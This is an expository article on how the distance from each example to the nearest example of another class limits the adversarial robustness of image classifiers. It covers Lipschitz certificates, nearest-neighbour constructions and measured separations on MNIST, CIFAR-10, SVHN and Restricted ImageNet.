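# Distance to the nearest out-of-class example as a limit on adversarial robustness

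## What the distance between classes limits

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to assign the same label to an input after someone makes a small, deliberate change to it. A classifier here is any function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a neural network that sorts photographs into cats, trucks and ships. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and if it flips the label, the changed input is called an adversarial example. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, give the example of an attacker who slightly defaces a stop sign so that an autonomous vehicle classifies it as a yield sign. The attacker in this setting targets the finished classifier and cannot interfere with its training.

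The data themselves limit how robust a classifier can be, regardless of how it is trained. If two examples of different classes lie close together, no classifier can label both correctly and keep both labels fixed under large perturbations. The distance from an example to the nearest example with a different label, called its out-of-class distance, therefore caps the robustness any classifier can reach at that example.

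Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, used this distance to argue that the robustness guarantees of their time fell far short of what the data allowed. They tabulated it for two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and compared half of it with the guarantees that published methods could prove.

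### The size of a perturbation

An image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel or, in a colour image, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation is a list of changes to these numbers, and a norm measures its overall size. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change.

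The L∞, L2 and L1 sizes of the same perturbation can differ greatly. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three channels each, or 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 8/255, a barely visible change, gives an L∞ size of 0.031, an L2 size of 1.74 and an L1 size of 96.4. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in all three norms.

The norm also determines which neighbour is nearest. Suppose one image differs from x by 0.5 in a single pixel, and another by 0.3 in each of two pixels. The first is nearer to x in L1 (0.5 against 0.6) but farther in L∞ (0.5 against 0.3). A statement about robustness is therefore incomplete without a norm, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes both the norm and the perturbation radius part of the specification. The radius, ε, is the largest change in that norm that the attacker may make. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*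 (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 in L∞ as the typical value for CIFAR-10.

### Robust radius, certificates and robust accuracy

Wang and colleagues define the robust radius of a classifier at x, written ρ(x), as the shortest distance from x to an input that receives another label. For a linear classifier, a formula gives this distance directly. For example, a classifier with two pixels as input might label an image positive if 3x₁ + 4x₂ exceeds 2.5. At the point (0.5, 0.5), the left side exceeds the threshold by 1. Dividing by the length of the weight vector (3, 4), which is 5, gives an L2 robust radius of 0.2. In L∞ the divisor is 3 + 4 = 7, so the radius is about 0.14.

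There is no such formula for deep networks. Deciding with certainty whether a common type of network is robust at a given radius is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues note in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), so the exact radius is usually impractical to compute for networks of useful size. One can often prove a lower bound on it, called the certified radius. If the robust radius at some image is 0.2 but a method can prove only that no perturbation below 0.1 changes the label, the certified radius is 0.1.

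The gap between a classifier's certified radius and its true robust radius can be arbitrarily large. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) construct a classifier that returns the same label for every input, so its robust radius is infinite, yet their own method certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. A small certified radius may therefore result from a weak proof even when the classifier is robust.

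Certificates are often computed from the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. Suppose a classifier computes a score f(x) and takes its label from the sign. To flip the label, a perturbation must bring the score to zero. A perturbation of size s can shift the score by at most L·s, so no perturbation smaller than |f(x)|/L can flip the label. For example, the function f(x) = 5(0.4 − x) has L = 5, because a step of 0.1 in x moves the output by 0.5. At x = 0.2 the score is 1 and the certified radius is 1/5 = 0.2, which in this case is also the robust radius. If L were known only to be at most 10, the certified radius at the same point would be 0.1. With more than two classes, Brau and colleagues replace |f(x)| with the gap between the two highest scores and, in L2, divide by √2·L.

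A network's Lipschitz constant L means little unless it is compared with the network's scores. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a network's scores by L produces a network with constant 1, the same decision boundary and the same robustness. A large score does not guarantee robustness either. Brau and colleagues plot the scores of an ordinary network, a ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image. The top class leads the runner-up by 10.2 at the image, but this lead vanishes within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network they built with a known Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

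All of this concerns stability, but a stable label can be wrong. As the tutorial puts it, a classifier that is confidently wrong at x "remains confidently wrong throughout a neighborhood of x". Robust accuracy measures both correctness and stability. It is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within ε. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly, and 60 of those 95 keep their label under every permitted perturbation, its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%. At ε = 0 the two are equal. Wang and colleagues, and later Yang and colleagues, call robust accuracy astuteness.

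### Two inequalities

Let x be an example in a dataset. Its out-of-class distance is

d(x) = the smallest ‖x − x′‖ over all examples x′ whose label differs from that of x,

where ‖·‖ is the chosen norm. In a dataset on the line with a cat at 0.2 and dogs at 0.6 and 0.9, the cat has d(x) = 0.4. Adding examples to a dataset can lower d(x) and can never raise it.

Now take any x′ of another class, write D for the distance ‖x − x′‖, and suppose that a classifier labels both x and x′ correctly. Then

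ρ(x) ≤ D, and ρ(x) + ρ(x′) ≤ D.

The classifier labels x′ differently from x, and x′ is at distance D from x, so the radius ρ(x), the shortest distance from x to a differently labelled input, is at most D. When x′ is the nearest example of another class, D equals d(x), so ρ(x) ≤ d(x).

The bound on the sum follows by contradiction. If ρ(x) + ρ(x′) were larger than D, the length of the line segment from x to x′, some point z on the segment would lie less than ρ(x) from x and less than ρ(x′) from x′. The classifier would then have to give z both the label of x and the label of x′, which is impossible because the labels differ and a classifier returns only one.

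The proof assumes only that the classifier labels the two examples correctly, so it applies to any classifier, including neural networks and nearest-neighbour rules. It also holds in every norm, because a point a fraction t of the way along the line is always tD from one end and (1 − t)D from the other. The point z is a valid input because blending two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 gives another image with values in that range.

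If a classifier is robust at ε on both examples, each radius is at least ε, so the two radii sum to at least 2ε. Since they can sum to at most D, ε can be at most D/2, the half-distance. The midpoint lies D/2 from each example, and if an attacker can move either example there, the classifier cannot determine which one it came from. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call two such examples adversarially indistinguishable and observe that any classifier gets at most one of them right. They include examples exactly 2ε apart, since the attacker can still reach the midpoint.

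Suppose inputs are one-dimensional, with an example of class A at 0.2 and an example of class B at 0.6, so that D = 0.4. The classifier predicts A below some boundary and B above it. A boundary at 0.4 gives both examples a robust radius of 0.2. A boundary at 0.55 gives the A example a radius of 0.35 and the B example a radius of 0.05. The two radii sum to 0.4 in both cases, so moving the boundary to increase one radius reduces the other by the same amount.

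Below ε = 0.2, half the distance between the two examples, a classifier can protect both. Between 0.2 and the full distance of 0.4, it can still label both correctly but can protect only one, as the boundary at 0.55 protects the A example against ε = 0.3. Above 0.4, a classifier that labels both correctly protects neither, because the attacker can turn either example into the other.

Papers use similar terms for different quantities, so readers can easily lose a factor of two when comparing them. Yang and colleagues call data r-separated when examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, so their r is half the distance. Wang and colleagues, in an earlier paper, call a set r-separated when any two examples within r of each other share a label, so their r is the full distance. Huster and colleagues write c for the full distance and derive a guarantee of c/2. From here on, "r-separation"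 follows Yang and colleagues' definition.

The radius at a single example x can also exceed half of d(x). If a third example, of class A, is added at 0.7, the B example at 0.6 has a neighbour of the other class only 0.1 away, so the smaller of their two radii can be at most 0.05. Boundaries at 0.55 and 0.65 give both of them a radius of 0.05 and give the A example at 0.2 a radius of 0.35. That is well above its half-distance of 0.2, and it doesn't reduce the radii of the other two. Such unequal radii are to be expected. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) makes the same point about samples near a class boundary, and adds that equal radii for all samples are not necessarily desirable.

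### Why correctness has to come in

Both inequalities depend on the classifier giving x and x′ different labels. Without that condition, the distance between them does not limit robustness. In the two-point example, if the boundary moves to 0.9, the A example has a radius of 0.7, which is more than the 0.4 that separates it from the B example. But the classifier now labels the B example A, so the radius of 0.3 around that example is the distance it can move while still being labeled incorrectly.

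The extreme case is the constant classifier, which labels every input A. It is robust at every input and every ε, but it is correct on only one class. Wang and colleagues note that no other classifier has a robust radius bounded away from zero everywhere, since any classifier with a boundary has inputs arbitrarily close to that boundary. This is one reason they measure robustness at examples from the data and also require correctness.

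At large ε, the constant classifier can be the best choice available. If the two examples above are equally likely and ε is 0.5, a classifier that labels both correctly has a robust accuracy of zero, while the constant one scores 50%. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion for three examples from three classes, any two of which are close enough that one perturbed input could come from either. When one of the three has at least half of the probability, always answering with its class gives the highest robust accuracy any classifier can achieve.

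A classifier can also trade accuracy for robustness less drastically. Béthune and colleagues average the certified radii over the examples, counting a radius as negative wherever the label is wrong. On a single class, the constant classifier maximises this average. On two classes together, the classifier that maximises it is usually less simple, but they prove that it can still mislabel nearly half of the examples, even when the classes do not overlap. A high average radius reported without the accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is good.

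Correct labels do not guarantee any robustness, because how close a classifier gets to the limit depends on where its boundary lies. *CÆNL* (2026) illustrates this with two examples of one class at (1/4, 2/5) and (1/4, 3/5) and two of the other at (3/4, 2/5) and (3/4, 3/5), so that each example is 1/2 away from the nearest example of the other class. A straight boundary midway between the classes gives each example a robust radius of 1/4, half that distance. Narrow spikes can then be added to the function that the network computes, placed so that they vanish at all four examples. The scores on those examples do not change and accuracy stays perfect, but the robust radius can become arbitrarily small.

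## Building a classifier that reaches the limit on a finite dataset

On a finite dataset, some classifiers attain the half-distance upper limit, so the limit is tight. Huster et al. and Yang et al. each construct such a classifier without training, using only distances to the data.

### A score that falls to zero around each example

Proposition 1 of Huster and colleagues concerns two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Suppose any two examples with different labels are more than c apart in an Lp norm with p ≥ 1, which includes L1, L2 and L∞. Then there is a function f with Lipschitz constant 2/c whose sign gives the correct label at every example and keeps giving it under every perturbation smaller than c/2. The function is

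f(x) = 1 − (2/c)‖x − x⁺‖ if ‖x − x⁺‖ < c/2,

f(x) = −1 + (2/c)‖x − x⁻‖ if ‖x − x⁻‖ < c/2,

f(x) = 0 otherwise,

where x⁺ is the positive example nearest to x and x⁻ the nearest negative one. The score is 1 at each positive example and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of c/2. Around negative examples it rises from −1 to 0 in the same way.

In the earlier example on the line, class A (positive) is at 0.2 and class B (negative) is at 0.6. The proposition requires a distance greater than c, but the proof also works when the distance equals c, so we can use c = 0.4. The slope 2/c is then 5, and between the examples the score is 5(0.4 − x), the function used above to illustrate a Lipschitz certificate. It falls from 1 at 0.2 to 0 at 0.4 and −1 at 0.6. The score is 0 below 0 and above 0.8.

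The proof first has to show that the conditions in the definition never conflict. If an input were within c/2 of both a positive and a negative example, those two examples would be less than c apart by the triangle inequality.

The classifier f also labels every example correctly after any perturbation δ smaller than c/2. For a positive example xᵢ, the positive example nearest to xᵢ + δ is at most ‖δ‖ away, because xᵢ is that close. Therefore f(xᵢ + δ) ≥ 1 − (2/c)‖δ‖, which is above zero. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the negative examples.

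To show that the Lipschitz constant is 2/c, Huster and colleagues check that each piece of the function satisfies this bound and note that the pieces join without jumps. We can also check the hardest case directly, where x lies at distance s from a positive example and x′ at distance t from a negative one, with s and t both below c/2. Their scores differ by (1 − 2s/c) − (−1 + 2t/c), which equals (2/c)(c − s − t). The two examples are at least c apart, so x and x′ are at least c − s − t apart, and the score changes by at most 2/c per unit of distance.

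For more than two classes, the classifier uses one such function per class, with that class as positive and all the others as negative, and predicts the class whose function has the highest value. Within c/2 of an example, the function for that example's class is positive and all the others are negative.

After the proposition, the paper calls this a "c/2-Lipschitz function", but the constant should be 2/c. With c = 0.4, a constant of c/2 = 0.2 would let the score change by at most 0.08 between the two examples, although it has to fall from 1 to −1.

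*Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (von Luxburg and Bousquet, 2004) studies functions that score at least 1 on every positive training example and at most −1 on every negative one. If the closest pair of examples with opposite labels is a distance D apart, such a function must drop by at least 2 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant cannot be smaller than 2/D. A score of 1 therefore certifies a radius of at most D/2.

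### Scoring each class by its distance

Yang and colleagues start from whole classes instead of a list of examples. Their Theorem 4.2 assumes that the data are r-separated. It gives every input x one score per class,

score of class i = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r,

and assigns x to the class with the smallest score.

A member x of class y has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class, because the other classes are at least 2r away. The theorem depends on a lemma about this margin of 2. Moving x by a distance s changes its distance to any class by at most s, so each score changes by at most s/r. If s is less than r, the score of class y stays below 1 and every other score stays above 1, so the label cannot change. The lemma requires the s/r bound only within r of x, so a classifier that changes abruptly far from the data can still meet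 this requirement.

Suppose class A consists of the single point 0 and class B of the single point 1, so that r = 0.5. The input 0.4 is 0.4 from A and 0.6 from B, so its scores are 0.8 and 1.2, and the classifier labels it A. At 0.5 both scores are 1, and however the classifier breaks the tie, a perturbation of exactly r changes the label of one of the two points. Yang and colleagues state the result for perturbations up to and including r, which is therefore slightly too strong when the classes are exactly 2r apart. The guarantee holds for every perturbation smaller than r.

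The table applies both constructions to these two points, with c = 1 and class A as the positive class.

| Input | Piecewise function f | Distance score for A | Distance score for B | Label by distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | A |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | B |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | B |

The piecewise function f is zero at −0.6 and at 3, so it leaves those inputs without a label, while the distance scores label every point on the line except the midpoint. Between 0 and 1, half the difference between the two distance scores equals f exactly. At 0.4, for example, both are (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2.

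Von Luxburg and Bousquet give formulas for the smallest and largest functions that take the values 1 and −1 at the examples and have the lowest possible Lipschitz constant, which is 2 in this case. At the input 0.4 both formulas give 0.2, so every such function has that value there. At the input 3 they give −5 and 3, and any score in between, positive or negative, is compatible with the data. Reaching the limit on the examples therefore determines the classifier's output between the closest opposing examples but can leave the label undetermined elsewhere.

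### The nearest-neighbour rule

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule gives an input the label of the closest training example. If a finite dataset is treated as the whole of each class, this is the same rule as in Theorem 4.2, because the class with the smallest score is the class of the closest example. Von Luxburg and Bousquet proved the two-class version sixteen years before Yang and colleagues. They took the distance to the nearest negative example, subtracted the distance to the nearest positive one, and divided by D, the distance between the closest pair of examples from opposite classes. The resulting function has the lowest possible Lipschitz constant, 2/D, and its sign gives the nearest-neighbour label.

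But the theorem assumes that we know the full support of each class, which is the set of all inputs the class can produce. A training set contains only some of these inputs. Yang and colleagues point out that their classifier therefore differs from the nearest-neighbour rule on any finite sample and coincides with it only when the supports are known or the sample grows without limit.

A nearest-neighbour classifier built from a finite training set can misclassify inputs that the theorem's classifier gets right. Suppose class A can produce any number from 0 to 0.6 and class B any number from 1 to 1.4. The gap is 0.4, so r = 0.2, and the theorem's classifier puts its boundary at 0.8. Every possible input then has a robust radius of at least 0.2. Now suppose the training set holds one A example, at 0, and one B example, at 1. The nearest-neighbour boundary is at 0.5. A new A input at 0.45 gets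 the right label but has a robust radius of only 0.05, and one at 0.6 gets the wrong label even without a perturbation.

On the training examples, the nearest-neighbour rule does better than the piecewise function. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) defines the margin m(x) as the distance from x to the nearest example of a wrong class minus the distance to the nearest example of the right class. A perturbation of size s changes each distance by at most s, so no perturbation smaller than m(x)/2 can flip a correct label. A training example is its own nearest example of the right class, at distance zero, so its margin is its out-of-class distance d(x) and its robust radius is at least d(x)/2.

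This holds for each example separately, whereas the piecewise function applies one value of c to the whole dataset. In the earlier dataset with A examples at 0.2 and 0.7 and a B example at 0.6, c is 0.1 and the piecewise function protects every example only up to a distance of 0.05. The nearest-neighbour rule has boundaries at 0.4 and 0.65, so it protects the example at 0.2 up to a distance of 0.2 and the other two up to 0.05.

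The bound m(x)/2 can be well below the true radius. Sitawarin and Wagner note that it is tight only when x lies on the line segment between its nearest right-class and nearest wrong-class examples. In the plane, let the only A example be (0, 0) and the only B example be (1, 0), and let x be an A input at (0, 1). Its L2 distance is 1 to the A example and 1.41 to the B example, so the bound certifies a radius of 0.21. The decision boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.5, so the true radius is 0.5.

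### From a score margin to a certified radius

The margin arguments above are special cases of a general rule for classifiers that compute one score per class and choose the highest. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, with the same Lp norm measuring changes in the input and in the list. The L2 rule given earlier is one case of a formula that Brau and colleagues state for every such norm:

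certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (2^(1/q) · L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

A perturbation of size s moves the list of scores by at most L·s, so the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2^(1/q)·L·s. In L2, the gap shrinks most when the top score falls by L·s/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the factor 2^(1/q) is √2. In L∞, each score can move by the full L·s, so the factor is 2. In L1, the two movements share a total of L·s, so the factor is 1.

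Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the L2 case in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. If a network with Lipschitz constant L = 2 gives an image the scores 3.1, 1.7 and 0.2, the gap between the top two scores is 1.4 and the certified L2 radius is 1.4/(√2 · 2), or about 0.49.

For two classes, the same formula gives the guarantee of Theorem 4.2 once the signs of the distance scores are reversed, so that the highest score determines the predicted class. Moving the input a distance s changes each score by at most s/r. The pair of scores therefore changes by at most √2·s/r in L2, so the Lipschitz constant L is at most √2/r. At an example, the two scores differ by at least 2, which certifies a radius of 2/(√2 · √2/r) = r.

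With ten classes, however, the bound on L grows to √10/r, and the formula certifies only about 0.45r. The classifier is no less robust, but the certified radius shrinks because the formula bounds all ten scores together, although only two of them matter for any change of label. The lemma of Yang and colleagues bounds each score separately and still gives r.

### Finding such a function by training

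The constructions so far store every example and measure distances to it. A neural network has to reproduce this behaviour with its weights, and several results show that large enough networks can. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) expresses the robustness radius as a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between examples of different classes, and studies how many parameters a network needs for each ρ between 0 and 1.

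*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives conditions on a training set of m examples in d dimensions under which a network exists that classifies every example correctly and has no adversarial examples around them. The network's depth grows with log m, and its width, the number of units per layer, grows with d·m. A much narrower network can suffice. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) proves that a width logarithmic in m is necessary and sufficient for a robustness radius that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

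A network that computes the right function may still lack a good certificate. A quick way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the norms of its layers. Huster and colleagues prove a lower limit on this product in L∞ for networks with ReLU units, which output max(z, 0). For any line through the input space, the product is at least half the total of all the changes in the function's slope along the line and the absolute slopes at its two ends.

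Their piecewise function shows how far the product can exceed the true constant. For the examples at 0.2 and 0.6, its slopes are 0, 5, −5, 5 and 0. The sizes of the changes add up to 30 and the end slopes are zero, so the product is at least 15, three times the true constant of 5. The certified radius at each example is then at most 1/15, or about 0.067, although the true radius is 0.2. Adding another class A example at 1.0 would raise the product to at least 20 and leave the true constant at 5. Béthune and colleagues avoid this limit with units that sort their inputs instead of cutting them off at zero. Networks of this type have a constant of at most 1 by design and can approximate any function with that constant. When two classes are separated, some network of this type classifies them without error.

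Training still has to find suitable weights. To build the certificate into the training objective, Tsuzuku and colleagues choose a target radius ε and add √2·L·ε to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss. The true class then has to lead by the margin that certifies ε. Béthune and colleagues show that, among functions with Lipschitz constant 1, the one that minimises cross-entropy, a standard training loss, need not make the fewest errors. Multiplying the scores by a larger factor inside the loss favours accuracy over robustness.

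### New images

Huster and colleagues warn that their function probably generalises poorly. This is because its score is zero for any new image that lies c/2 or more from every training image. The nearest-neighbour rule still labels such images, and Sitawarin and Wagner found that it labels 96.8% of MNIST test images correctly from raw pixels. The bound m(x)/2 certifies 81% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 41% at 1, 10% at 1.5 and fewer than 1% at 2. Unlike a training image, a test image is some distance from its nearest neighbour of the right class, and that distance is subtracted from its margin. Some of the decline may also be due to the looseness of the bound.

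Von Luxburg and Bousquet caution that choosing freely among all Lipschitz functions can overfit, and they calculate how slowly more data helps. They take two samples of n points and measure the largest possible difference between a function's averages on them, given a limit on its Lipschitz constant. In a cube with d ≥ 3 dimensions, this difference shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). At the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, halving it would take 2^3072 times as many examples. Photographs fill only a small part of that cube, so the difference may shrink much faster for them.

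*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that separation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned. For any dataset size, it constructs a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. Accurate classification is easy, since it requires only the sign of the last input coordinate. Yet every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family and over training sets of that size. These distributions are artificial, and natural images may be far easier to learn from, but showing this requires evidence other than the existence of a robust classifier.

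## Measuring the distances on an image dataset

To apply the limit to a real dataset, a researcher must measure the distances between its images. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found no standard way to measure the separation between classes on a concrete dataset. Published distances therefore depend on each researcher's choices. The researcher first fixes the norm, pixel scale and resolution, then chooses which sets of images to compare and searches them for each image's nearest neighbour of another class. Finally, the researcher inspects the closest pairs and reports the distances before and after removing any images.

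### Norm, pixel scale and resolution

Distances have to be measured in the norm that limits the attacker, because a distance in one norm gives only a loose bound in another. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured several datasets in four norms. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two images with different labels are 2.83 apart in L2. Since each image has 3,072 values, this implies an L∞ distance of at least 2.83/√3072, or 0.051, between any two images with different labels. Half of that is 0.026, which is below the usual L∞ radius of 0.031, so the L2 figure alone cannot rule out a conflict at that radius. The minimum L∞ distance, measured directly, is 0.211, and half of that is well above 0.031, which does rule out a conflict. For an L2 attacker, half the L2 minimum is 1.42, about ten times the radius of 36/255 that *Intriguing Properties of Robust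 Classification* describes as common in the literature.

Distances and ε must also use the same pixel scale. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives the scale from 0 to 1. Many training pipelines then subtract the mean of each colour channel, which leaves distances unchanged, and divide by the channel's standard deviation, which increases them. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a distance of 0.2 becomes 0.8. Comparing that with an ε on the 0 to 1 scale would overstate the limit fourfold.

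Resolution affects L1 and L2 distances much more than L∞ distances. If we enlarge two images by replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of the same colour, every difference occurs four times. The L1 distance therefore quadruples and the L2 distance doubles, but the L∞ distance, which is the largest single difference, stays the same. Shrinking images by averaging blocks of pixels can lower the L∞ distance, because differences inside a block may partly cancel, but cannot raise it.

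The minimum distances that Park and colleagues measured between differently labelled training images follow this pattern. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, is a set of colour photographs in ten classes, but its images are 96 × 96 pixels.

| Dataset | Values per image | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 14.6 | 2.40 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 65.9 | 2.83 | 0.211 |
| STL-10 | 27,648 | 1,902 | 15.25 | 0.369 |

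The minimum distance grows 29-fold in L1, 5.4-fold in L2 and 1.7-fold in L∞ from CIFAR-10 to STL-10. Enlarging the same images threefold in width and height would multiply the distances by 9, 3 and 1, so resolution explains only part of the growth. STL-10 also has only 5,000 labelled training images, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, and a smaller set is less likely to contain a close pair.

### Which images to compare

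Most datasets have a training set and a test set, so the distance from an image to the nearest image of another class can be measured in three ways. Train-train distances are between training images, test-test distances are between test images, and test-train distances are from test images to training images.

Only test-test distances strictly bound a reported test score, because a classifier can mislabel training images without lowering that score. Suppose ε is 0.03, a test image of class A lies at 0.50 on a line, and a training image of class B lies at 0.54. They are less than 2ε apart, so no classifier can be correct and robust on both. But a classifier that predicts A for everything below 0.6 is correct and robust on the test image, and its error on the training image doesn't affect the test score. If the image at 0.54 were also in the test set, every classifier would fail to be correct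 and robust on at least one of the two, which would lower its score.

The distance between a test image and a training image limits robustness at the test image only under an assumption about the classifier. The limit is the full distance if the classifier only has to label the training image correctly, and half the distance if it must be equally robust at both images. In the example, a classifier with its boundary at 0.535 labels both images correctly and is robust at the test image for ε = 0.03, but it has almost no robustness at the training image.

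Train-train distances limit how robustly a method can fit its training set. Dai and colleagues build their bound from training examples, so it applies to robust accuracy on those examples. Comparing the bound with a test score requires assuming that test images are about as close to images of other classes as training images are.

The size of each set also affects the minimum. CIFAR-10 has 1.125 billion train-train pairs with different labels, 450 million test-train pairs and 45 million test-test pairs. If all the images come from the same source, the minimum over fewer pairs will tend to be larger. STL-10 also fits this explanation. It has 8,000 test images and 5,000 training images, so it has more test-train than train-train pairs, and its test-train minimum is smaller than its train-train minimum in every norm that Park and colleagues used (0.345 against 0.369 in L∞, for example).

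### Searching for the nearest neighbour

An exact search computes the distance from each image to every image of another class and keeps the smallest. CIFAR-10's training set has 1.125 billion pairs of images from different classes, and each image has 3,072 values, so the search requires about 3.5 trillion subtractions. At three operations per value (subtract, take the absolute value, compare with the largest so far), a processor that performs a trillion operations per second needs about ten seconds. Moving the data through memory takes extra time, but one machine is enough.

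ImageNet is much larger. The version most researchers use has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and at the common resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, each image has 150,528 values. Comparing the 820 billion pairs takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ subtractions, some 36,000 times as many as for CIFAR-10, and the same processor would need more than four days.

Some shortcuts speed up the search and keep it exact. In L∞, the program can drop a pair as soon as one pixel value differs by more than the smallest distance found so far for that image. It can also compare small versions of the images first, made by averaging blocks of pixels. Averaging never increases the L∞ distance, so any pair that is too far apart in the small versions is also too far apart at full size. In L2, the squared distance equals ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2x·x′, so most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics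 processors do quickly. Rounding errors in this formula can give two identical images a small non-zero distance, so the closest pairs are worth recomputing directly.

An approximate search is faster but can miss the nearest neighbour. The distance it returns is still the distance to some image of another class, so it can be too large but never too small. If the nearest such image is 0.2 away and the search returns one at 0.3, the half-distance comes out as 0.15 instead of 0.1. Searching a random subset of the images, or choosing neighbours in one norm and measuring their distance in another, can also make it too large. An approximate search can therefore confirm that a close pair exists but cannot rule one out.

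### The separation of four datasets

Yang and colleagues ran an exact L∞ search on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. SVHN consists of photographed house-number digits, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as cat and dog. The training sets range from 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 to 257,748 for Restricted ImageNet, whose images they reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The table lists their minimum distances and typical attack radii, and adds half of each minimum distance.

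| Dataset | ε | Minimum train-train | Half | Minimum test-train | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 | 0.406 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.110 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.055 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.112 |

Every half-distance is larger than the ε beside it. So for each of these training sets, after the removals described below, some classifier can label every image correctly and keep every label fixed within the usual radius. Some classifier can also do this for the test images while labeling the training images correctly, unless two test images of different classes lie close together. Yang and colleagues did not report distances between test images, so their table does not strictly bound a test score.

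They describe the separation as three to seven times the typical radius, using the full distance. With the half-distance, the train-train ratios are 3.7 for MNIST, 3.4 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for SVHN. Restricted ImageNet falls outside their range, since its full distance is 36 times ε and its half-distance 18 times. This is mostly because its ε is small, little more than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. At 8/255, the radius for the other two colour datasets, its half-distance would be only 2.9 times the radius.

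SVHN has the smallest separation between classes. Its train-train minimum of 0.094 is 24/255, so the closest pair differs by at most 24 steps in any pixel value. Half of that is 12 steps, so a classifier can be robust on both images at ε = 8/255 but not at 16/255. The closest test-train pair is 28 steps apart, so a classifier can't be robust on both of those images at 16/255 either, although it can still be robust on the test image by giving up robustness on the training image.

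We can infer little about robust accuracy from a conflict at the minimum distance. If the closest SVHN pair were the only one within 32 steps, it would force a classifier to fail on only one of more than 73,000 images. Percentiles of the distances are more useful because the minimum does not show how many other pairs are nearly as close.

### Duplicates and wrong labels

The SVHN figure of 0.094 is for a cleaned training set. Yang and colleagues found one image that occurs twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and a very noisy pair, also labelled 1 and 5, in which the label 1 is clearly wrong. They removed three of the 73,257 examples. Before that, the minimum was zero because the two copies of the repeated image are identical. In Restricted ImageNet, they set aside three images that each occur twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy examples. The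 published minimum of 0.180 must exclude at least the duplicates, because otherwise it would also be zero.

If two identical images have different labels, the minimum distance is zero in every norm. A wrong label on a single image usually has a milder effect. Suppose two cats lie at 0.20 and 0.25 on a line and a dog lies at 0.60. The smallest distance between classes is 0.35, but it drops to 0.05 if an annotator labels the second cat as a dog. The mislabeled cat now counts as out-of-class for other cats, and images of the same kind often lie closer together than images of different kinds. For the same reason, assigning labels at random lowered the train-train minimum on all four datasets when Yang and colleagues tried it.

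Wrong labels are common enough to matter. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, trained classifiers to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets and showed each flagged example to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong when fewer than three of the five agreed with it. They confirmed 15 errors in MNIST's test set (0.15% of the images) and 54 in CIFAR-10's (0.54%). The rates were much higher for CIFAR-100 (5.85%) and ImageNet's validation set (5.83%). These rates are lower bounds, since the workers checked only flagged images.

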